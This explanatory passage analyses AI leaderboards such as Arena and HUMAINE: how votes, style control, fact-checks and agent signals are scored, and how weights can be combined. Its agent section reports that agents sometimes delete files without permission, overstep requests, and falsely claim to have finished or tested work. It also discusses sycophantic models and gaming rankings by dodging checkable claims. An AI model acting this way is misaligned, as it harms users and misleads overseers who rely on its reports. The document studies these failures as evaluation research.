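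Arena is free for visitors, but since September 2025 it has sold evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* reports that Arena charges AI labs by the number of comparisons, which it calls battles. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that sales reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

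Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. It has published its ranking software and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the calculations but not most of the votes.

### Prompt categories and style control

Arena first responded to the complaint that a single score hides too much by publishing separate rankings for different types of prompt. One of these, Arena Expert, covers prompts that call for expertise, and Arena recommends it for telling the leading models apart.

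A category changes what people ask the models, while a dimension changes what people judge in the answers. Researchers can combine the two:

| Question to the rater | All prompts | Medical prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | Overall score | Category score |
| Which answer is more accurate? | Accuracy score | Accuracy score for medicine |

Arena's votes fill only the first row. A model that leads on medical prompts may know more medicine, or it may explain things more kindly to worried people. Category scores are also less precise. A category with 5% of the votes has margins of error about 4.5 times as wide as the full ranking's.

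Arena also uses style control, which estimates how much length and formatting influence voters and removes that influence from the scores. The estimate is possible because the same model writes longer answers than its rival in some battles and shorter ones in others.

Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of the battles where A's answer is longer, and in 50% of those where it is shorter. On the Elo scale, A leads by 147 points in the first group and the models are tied in the second. Style control with a simple regression gives A a lead of 74 points for its own strength, and adds 74 points for whichever model wrote the longer answer. If A writes the longer answer in 80% of battles, it wins 66% of them overall, so style control reduces its lead from 115 points to 74.

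Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to its regression.

Style control can remove credit that an answer deserves, because a longer answer may win by including a useful fact rather than by padding. It also doesn't correct for false claims. If two answers have the same length and layout but one contains an invented date, the regression makes no adjustment for the error. Arena accepts that a chatbot deserves some credit for good style, and says the real concern is style that hides errors.

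Arena has applied a similar correction to the tone of answers. In 2025, it described this work as splitting preference into parts such as tone, formatting and emotional resonance. Arena derives these parts from overall votes, so they can show how many votes a warm tone wins but not whether the reply suited the person who received it.

### Private tests and unequal data

The best-known criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard. They found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

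Choosing the highest of many scores rewards luck. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, a score has a standard error of about 11 points if the opponents are equally strong and have well-established ratings. If a developer tested 27 identical models, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average. The versions a developer tests also differ, so private tests let the developer pick the one that voters like best.

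Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data from Arena's battles and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Developers can train on these conversations. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a set of difficult Arena prompts, so this result doesn't show how many points the training would add on the live site.

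Arena defended private testing in 2025, writing that if it helps developers suit their models to millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is a reasonable defence if preference is the goal, but pleasing more people doesn't always make a model better. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, did well with users.

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allow developers to test several versions anonymously and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues recommended a fixed limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores, but Arena has adopted neither. If a model's votes date from before its release, Arena does label the score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes completely remove the gain from luck only if the old ones no longer count. If 1,000 old votes are counted with 3,000 new ones, about a quarter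 of the 22 points remains.

Arena may still show new and leading models more often than others. Its regression reweights the battles so that this doesn't bias the scores, but developers whose models appear more often can still receive more conversations to train on.

Arena changed its rules after Meta's Llama 4 entry turned out, in April 2025, to be a version customised to please voters rather than the one the public could download. Willison (2025) reproduces Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena added the public version to the site and released more than 2,000 battles for inspection. It now removes a model if the public version differs from the one it tested.

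#### How few votes can change the top rank

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues searched about 57,000 Arena votes for those that most influenced the rankings. Removing two votes changed which model ranked first.

This finding is less serious than it sounds. If 9,999 votes between two models split 5,000 to 4,999, removing two votes for the leader also reverses the order, and it is sensible to treat the models as tied. Arena has always published confidence intervals, which show when neighbouring models are too close to separate. The finding is a good reason not to call a model "best" because it leads by a few points. The same caution applies to a leaderboard with four dimensions, where each dimension has its own first place.

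Deliberate cheating is a greater danger. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), co-written by members of the Arena team, showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an anonymous answer more than 95% of the time. In a simulation, about a thousand dishonest votes were then enough to change the ranking. The paper also proposed defences.

### Facts checked by software

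Arena added factual accuracy to its text and search rankings in July 2026, as an option visitors must switch on. Arena draws a random sample of battles, and software splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these probabilities using claims whose truth people or other reliable sources have already established. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual contest, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

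When visitors switch the option on, they see one score that combines these contests with the votes and gives facts a weight of 25%. Arena has also published how each model's score changes at other weights, including facts alone.

The first results covered more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles. In the text battles, answers contained an average of five checkable claims, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors occurred independently, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one error. The real share is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Arena also calls the checking "very pedantic", so some of the errors are trivial.

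Models' factual scores had only a weak positive correlation with their preference scores. When facts count for more, the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models rise or stay level, while those of Anthropic's and Google's models fall or stay level. Voters' scores for new models rose over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models also became steadily more factual. In July 2026, the most factual Google models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025.

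An overall vote hides these differences. The weak correlation also fits Wu and Aji's experiment, in which planted errors hardly affected the crowd's votes. However, some of the weakness may come from mistakes by the AI checkers, and a model can lose votes for reasons unrelated to facts.

The scoring rule averages claims without considering how many there are or how much they matter. An answer with nine true claims and one false one therefore loses to an answer with a single true claim, and a wrong dose of medicine counts the same as a wrong middle name. If only one answer makes checkable claims and they are mostly true, the contest is a tie, so a model can never lose by avoiding claims. Arena relies on voters to penalize evasive answers.

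### Scoring agents by what happens while they work

Arena has largely stopped using side-by-side votes to rank agents. People now bring it long tasks, such as building a website or analysing a file, and few would supervise two agents at once. The site assigns each session to one model at random and records what happens. During one week before the ranking's launch in June 2026, Arena (2026) recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code.

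Random assignment should give every model a similar mix of tasks and users, so their average scores can be compared directly without side-by-side ratings. Otherwise, one model might score badly because people gave it harder tasks.

The ranking began with five signals but used four by November. Arena (2026) averages the four with equal weights. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index for three kinds of misconduct. The table shows where each signal comes from.

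| Signal | What it records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Whether the user finally approves or rejects the work | The user's clicks |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise or more complaint | The user's words, sorted by Arena |
| Steerability | How often the user has to correct the agent, and whether the corrections work | The user's words, sorted by Arena |
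| Bash reliability | How often the agent's commands to the computer fail through its own fault | An AI judge |
| Unauthorised action | Whether the agent goes beyond the request or its permissions | Probably AI analysis |
| False attribution | Whether the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts | Probably AI analysis |
| Deceptive completion | Whether the agent claims to have finished when it hasn't | Probably AI analysis |

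The last three measures are probably judged automatically. Arena's definitions don't name a judge, but they don't mention asking users either, and the first release compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions, far more than people could read at a reasonable cost. Arena found that newer models generally did better, though even leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not made.

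A user's approval isn't enough to measure task completion, because the user may believe an agent's false report. If an agent says it has tested a program when it hasn't, the user may click "approve" and raise the agent's score for task completion. The fact-checking software would also miss this deceptive completion, since no web page records whether the agent ran the test.

Signals are hard to define well. Arena's steerability signal originally measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Over 1,000 turns, an agent that made 100 mistakes and fixed 90 would have scored 90%, while one that made ten and fixed eight would have scored 80%, despite leaving only two unfixed. Since September 30, Arena has counted every turn it can judge, so an agent also gets credit for being right the first time.

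Separate signals can change which model a person should choose. On November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall ranking in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) by 107 points. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher on task completion, at 1,346 against 1,338, so Fable's lead must come from the other signals. The median task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet, so somebody who cares only about task completion has little reason to pay four times as much for Fable.

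### The approaches side by side

| | Arena's votes | HUMAINE's separate questions | Arena's fact-checks | Arena's agent signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Unpaid visitors | Paid panel with quotas | AI agents with web search | Users and AI judges |
| Published volume | 82 million votes | About 24,000 comparisons | Over 2 million claims | About 1.1 million sessions |
| Easiest way to cheat | Recognise a model and vote for it | Train a model to make a good impression | Make fewer checkable claims | Claim success falsely |
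| Best use | Predicting which chatbot people will like | Seeing how groups and qualities differ | Comparing how often models state falsehoods | Choosing an agent for a type of work |

#### Cost and statistical power

Arena gives its voters free use of the models instead of money, so each extra vote costs it only the computing. HUMAINE paid participants about £2.25 per comparison. Experts cost far more. Sacra reports that Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to grade AI outputs, charges labs $60 to $200 an hour, so a twenty-minute check of one answer would cost $20 to $67.

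Ties also raise the cost of detecting a difference between models. Researchers need about 4,900 non-tied votes to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that one model wins 52% of them. At HUMAINE's tie rates, that takes about 5,500 comparisons for the overall winner and 14,000 for trust, ethics and safety. Paying participants would cost about £12,000 for the first and £32,000 for the second. The larger sum would also cover all the other questions, so the budget for measuring every question depends on the one with the most ties.

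The best argument for a single vote is that people can usually decide which answer they prefer, and they can weigh qualities that no researcher thought to put on a form. They also need no training in what "trust" or "fluidity" means. A single factor explains about 65% of the variation in HUMAINE's five answers, so one good question captures much of what the form records.

But even 82 million votes can't correct for false claims that most voters overlook. Arena's AutoEval scores, introduced in July 2026, have the same limitation because they come from AI models trained to predict visitors' votes. They give a new model a provisional score before people have voted on it.

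#### Gaming

Developers can use private testing to game any leaderboard that lets them see their scores before publishing them, whether it has one dimension or ten. Asking a crowd separate questions gives some protection against flattery, but not much if raters mistake confidence for accuracy. A paid panel is harder to flood with dishonest votes than an open site because the organisers choose who takes part.

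Combining different kinds of evidence, such as fact-checks and votes, probably protects better than adding questions to the same form. A chatbot that avoids checkable claims may do well in the fact-check, but it will lose votes. One that invents impressive details will do badly in the fact-check, even if it wins votes. However, relying on AI judges introduces a bias toward their own answers, which Arena found they prefer 70% more often than people do.

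#### Whose opinion is it?

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, said early on that it believed an open site would attract people who accurately reflected the users of language models. Nobody can check this from the votes. The site sets no quotas for age, country or anything else, and a few enthusiasts can vote many times. Arena's FAQ describes the voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users.

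HUMAINE can adjust its results to match the populations of the United States and Britain on the characteristics it records. However, its participants are paid to chat, whereas many of Arena's visitors have a real question or job to do. This makes HUMAINE more representative of people and Arena more representative of demanding tasks. Age changed HUMAINE's rankings more than ethnicity or politics did, so Arena could learn a lot by asking a random sample of its voters their age.

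#### Choosing a model

A company that wants a chatbot its customers will enjoy can start with the overall votes. A school that wants help with history homework should look at the fact-checks, and may reasonably choose a model that voters rank a few places lower. For computer work, the agent signals and the cost per task are more useful than votes or fact-checks.

No part of Arena would help a charity choose a chatbot for bereaved people. Visitors who praise an agent are usually pleased with its work, which has little to do with how it responds to grief. Arena also doesn't rank models by how often they insult people or write hateful text. Unauthorised actions can do harm, but they are different from toxic language, since an agent can delete someone's files without insulting anyone.

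### Does any leaderboard ask a crowd about all three qualities?

None of the leaderboards discussed so far collects crowd ratings of factual accuracy, toxicity and emotional intelligence together, although a smaller or newer one may. HUMAINE and HELM Instruct come closest, but neither has a separate question for accuracy or emotional intelligence. EQ-Bench uses an AI judge instead of a crowd.

Prolific's alignment leaderboard also relies on AI judges, which score answers from 1 to 5. Prolific compared its main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with 50 people and found a correlation of 0.84. It also reports that its judges' bias towards their own group of models was 0.01 points. This is consistent with Arena's finding on self-preference, because a tiny difference in score can decide many close comparisons, and the two companies used different judges and tasks.

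Arena could probably fill the gap at the lowest cost. It already sends a random sample of battles to its fact-checking agents, and it could send another sample to paid raters and ask them one question about toxicity. It has an advantage over any paid panel in measuring emotional intelligence, because some of its visitors write about their own troubles. Arena could ask them whether the reply helped, then ask again a week later.

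## Should the dimensions be put back into one number?

A single total helps anyone who has to pick one model, but its weights can decide which model wins, and people with different needs want different weights. A leaderboard should therefore publish the separate scores first and state the weights behind any total.

The table shows three invented chatbots, scored from 0 to 100 on each quality. A high toxicity score means the chatbot is rarely toxic. The last three columns give totals under different weights. Where one quality has a weight of 60%, the other two have 20% each.

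| Chatbot | Accuracy | Freedom from toxicity | Emotional intelligence | Equal weights | 60% accuracy | 60% toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 60 | 73.3 | **80** | 72 |
| B | 75 | 95 | 70 | 80.0 | 78 | **86** |
| C | 70 | 80 | 95 | **81.7** | 77 | 81 |

Each chatbot comes first once, and small changes in the weights can change the winner. If the other two qualities split the remaining weight equally, C leads when accuracy has less than 50% of the weight, B leads from 50% to about 54%, and A leads above that. At 52%, only 0.6 points separate the three.

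Comparing the chatbots in pairs and counting how many dimensions each one wins removes the need to choose weights, but it still weights every dimension equally and ignores the margins. B wins under this method because it beats A on toxicity and emotional intelligence, and C on accuracy and toxicity. C's 25-point lead over B on emotional intelligence counts no more than B's five-point lead over C on accuracy.

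Equal weights aren't neutral either. Emotional intelligence scores differ by up to 35 points here and accuracy scores by only 20, so emotional intelligence has more influence on the total. A common fix is to rescale each dimension so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. B then leads with an average of 51, ahead of C with 47 and A with 33. But adding a chatbot that nobody would choose, D, with scores of 70, 20 and 60, moves B from first to third. D's toxicity score widens the toxicity scale, which shrinks B's advantage, and the averages become 60 for C, 56 for A and 51 for B.

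### Four alternatives to a fixed total

A leaderboard can set a minimum score on toxicity and exclude chatbots below it before comparing the other scores. A minimum of 75 excludes A, and C then beats B on the average of the other two scores. A minimum of 85 leaves only B. This suits a school that will not accept an abusive chatbot however accurate it is, but it also excludes a chatbot that falls just short, however well it scores on everything else. Measurement error can exclude chatbots that meet the minimum. If scores have a standard error of 2, a chatbot whose true score is 76 will fall below 75 about 31% of the time. The minimum also means little unless the set of prompts is fixed.

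Another option is to list every model that no other model beats on all dimensions. A, B and C stay on the list, while D drops out because B beats it on everything. This needs no weights, but it doesn't rank the models, and the list can be long. If 20 models had unrelated scores on three dimensions, about seven would remain on average. Correlated scores shorten the list, but if the correlation comes from a halo effect, one likeable model may eliminate all the others without being better at everything.

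A profile gives each model's separate scores with their margins of error. Suppose every score in the table has an independent standard error of 2. With equal weights, C leads B by 1.7 points overall, which is about one standard error of that lead. C's lead on emotional intelligence is nearly nine times its standard error, a clear difference that is visible in the profile but not in the total. But a profile leaves the decision to the reader, and measuring the gap between two of a model's own scores takes more ratings than measuring either score alone.

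The fourth option is to let readers set the weights. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built a tool for this from Arena's votes. Users selected types of prompt, could give some of them double weight, and watched the ranking change. The tool had no separate scores for accuracy or tone, so users could weight types of prompt but not qualities of the answers.

Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI each used the tool in a 45-minute interview to choose among ten models. Broad categories often included irrelevant material, so participants removed parts of them. One participant, choosing a model for teaching mathematics, kept school and early university topics and left out advanced ones. Participants also read example prompts to check what a category contained. One ignored a model's 100% win rate because it came from too few votes. Only two used the double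 weighting, while another said they had mentally given one weak result less weight.

These people used their freedom sensibly, but the study did not test whether they chose better models than they would have from the ordinary ranking. Jung and colleagues warn that users may set weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. Someone who already has a favourite model can also adjust the weights until that model ranks first. Weights also can't correct a faulty score. If the accuracy score mostly measures how confident a chatbot sounds, a reader who gives accuracy 60% of the weight is mostly rewarding confidence.

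### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Social choice theory studies how to combine many rankings into one. Its best-known result, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in the early 1950s, is about voters and candidates, but Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply it to benchmarks by treating each measure as a voter and each model as a candidate. In those terms, Arrow asked for a rule that meets five conditions:

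1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. It produces a complete ranking that never goes in a circle.
3. If every dimension ranks A above B, so does the final ranking.
4. The final order of A and B depends only on how each dimension ranks those two.
5. No single dimension always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are at least three models and two dimensions. Counting head-to-head wins fails the second condition. If A's emotional intelligence score rose from 60 to 75, A would beat B on two dimensions, B would still beat C on two, and C would still beat A on two. Averaging each model's ranks avoids such circles but fails the fourth condition, because adding or moving a third model can change the order of the other two.

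Gordienko and colleagues looked for both problems in the results of 22 language models on 57 subjects. They searched sets of three models and three measures, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, and found circles in 51 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others under average ranks. These searches show only that the problems can occur. Head-to-head counting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of about 199,000 combinations of subject, models and measures. The figure was 81% for combinations with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

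Circles can't arise if the number of measures is odd and the models fit on a line where each measure has one best point and ranks models lower the farther they are from it. The original A, B and C fit on such a line in that order. When circles arise, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose within that group according to the user's priorities.

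#### What a common scale changes

The rules Arrow considered can use only rankings. An average also uses the size of the gaps between scores, so it breaks the fourth condition as Arrow wrote it. If C's emotional intelligence score fell from 95 to 75, C would still rank first on that dimension, but its equal-weight average would fall to 75, below B's 80. The final order of B and C would change even though their order on each dimension stayed the same.

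When scores share a common scale, it is reasonable to relax this condition and let the order of two models depend on their own scores, but not on any third model's. A weighted average then meets all five conditions, as long as no dimension has all the weight. It still fails the relaxed condition if the scales are stretched to fit the worst and best models, as D showed.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that having numbers doesn't remove the impossibility unless the numbers are also comparable, which here means comparable between dimensions. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) raises the same difficulty for benchmarks whose criteria use different scales. Ratings can't determine whether a ten-point gain in accuracy is worth as much as a ten-point gain in emotional intelligence, so somebody has to decide that by choosing the weights.

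The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out which kinds of comparison different rules need when applied to people's welfare. The table applies these rules to the three chatbots.

| Rule | What one must be able to compare | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | The value of a gain on one dimension with a gain on another | C with equal weights |
| Highest worst score, with ties decided by the next-worst | Whether a score on one dimension is better than a score on another | C |
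| Minimum standard for toxicity | Each toxicity score with the minimum | B if the minimum is 85 |
| Head-to-head wins | Only the order on each dimension | B |
| List of unbeaten models | Only the order on each dimension | A, B and C |

A crowd leaderboard has to combine people as well as dimensions, and the order can change the result. Suppose three raters each accept a chatbot only if it is both accurate and harmless. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is only harmless, and the third thinks it is only accurate. Two of the three call it accurate and two call it harmless, so it passes on each dimension, but two of the three reject it overall. Philosophers call this the doctrinal paradox, after a similar problem in courts with several judges. Plain averages avoid it if everyone rates everything and the same weights apply to all, but minimum standards and majority votes can still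 produce it.

### When groups of users want different models

Even well-chosen weights can leave a large group of users with no model they like near the top of the ranking. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, measure this with a property called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model left out, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. For a top three, the limit is a third of users.

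Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks them a to f. The top two are locally stable because 40% is less than half, but the top three are not, because 40% of users prefer f to all of them. Haghtalab and colleagues also describe a second population in which each pair of models gets the same split of votes as in the first, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The Bradley-Terry model produces the same ranking for both populations because it uses only the totals for each pair.

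To see whether this could happen on Arena, the researchers simulated users from its data. They used 20 leading models and the 20 largest prompt categories, and made a cluster of users around each category's Bradley-Terry ranking. When users stayed close to their cluster's ranking, the overall top four and top five failed the test. With more variation, only the top five failed, and with the most variation, every list passed. The simulation shows that Arena's method can leave out a large group, but real voters may not form such groups, since the same person may ask for both code and poems.

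The failures also look mild. According to an appendix in the January 2026 draft by Haghtalab and colleagues, two clusters with about 30% of the users ranked a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but it came sixth overall. That probably explains the result, because 30% exceeds the limits for a top four and a top five but is below the limit for a top three. But those clusters' second choices were the released Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ChatGPT-4o, which held the top two places overall. Local stability measures how many people prefer a missing model, but not how much they would gain from it.

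The proposed method builds the list in rounds. The first round picks models that suit many users, and each later round picks models for the users whom the earlier picks serve badly. A simpler version adds one model per round and ranks the models in the order it added them. In the simulation, both versions produced locally stable lists of every length.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. For a single list, it allows the dissatisfied share to be about 16 times the limit, which is more than 100% of users for any list of fewer than 16 models. The guarantee for a full ranking is at least four times looser. The method also has to choose each comparison based on the user's earlier answers, so Arena could not apply it to the votes it already has. In one simulated run, the simpler version needed 74,150 users and a median of five comparisons per user, while the other version needed 39,080 users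 and a median of 24.

Readers would also have to treat a ranking of this kind as a set of models to try, not as an order of quality. In the example, moving f up to third place would make the top three stable, although 60% of users rank f last. The method represents any large group, whatever its reasons, so if a third of users liked flattery, it would tend to move a flattering model up the list.

### The case for one number

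The best argument for a total is that people have to make decisions. A company that can install only one chatbot must rank A, B and C, and a profile of separate scores only postpones that step. Developers also need a single score for each answer when they train a model by reinforcement learning. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for which OpenAI had added a score based on users' clicks, shows how much the mix of signals in that single score matters.

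An overall ranking has weights even if nobody states them. Arena's weights each type of prompt according to how often visitors ask it, and Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts in a 2025 dataset concerned programming and AI. None of the eight Claude models in that data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The overall ranking would therefore have been a poor guide for a company that mainly analyses data.

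Voters also apply their own weights. Jung and colleagues used two AI models to check answers to 2,143 mathematical problems from Arena. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still chose a winner 56% of the time, so they must have been judging something besides correctness. If the weights are published, critics can at least see how much accuracy counts and argue that it should count for more.

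A leaderboard can give a total score and also show how much it depends on the weights. For the three chatbots, C comes first under 48% of all possible weightings, B under 35% and A under 17%. Treating every weighting as equally likely is a choice, so these shares shouldn't become another ranking. Publishing the range of weights under which each model leads would be more useful. A buyer who cares most about accuracy could then see that, if the other dimensions share the remaining weight equally, A is the right choice only when accuracy gets more than about 54%.
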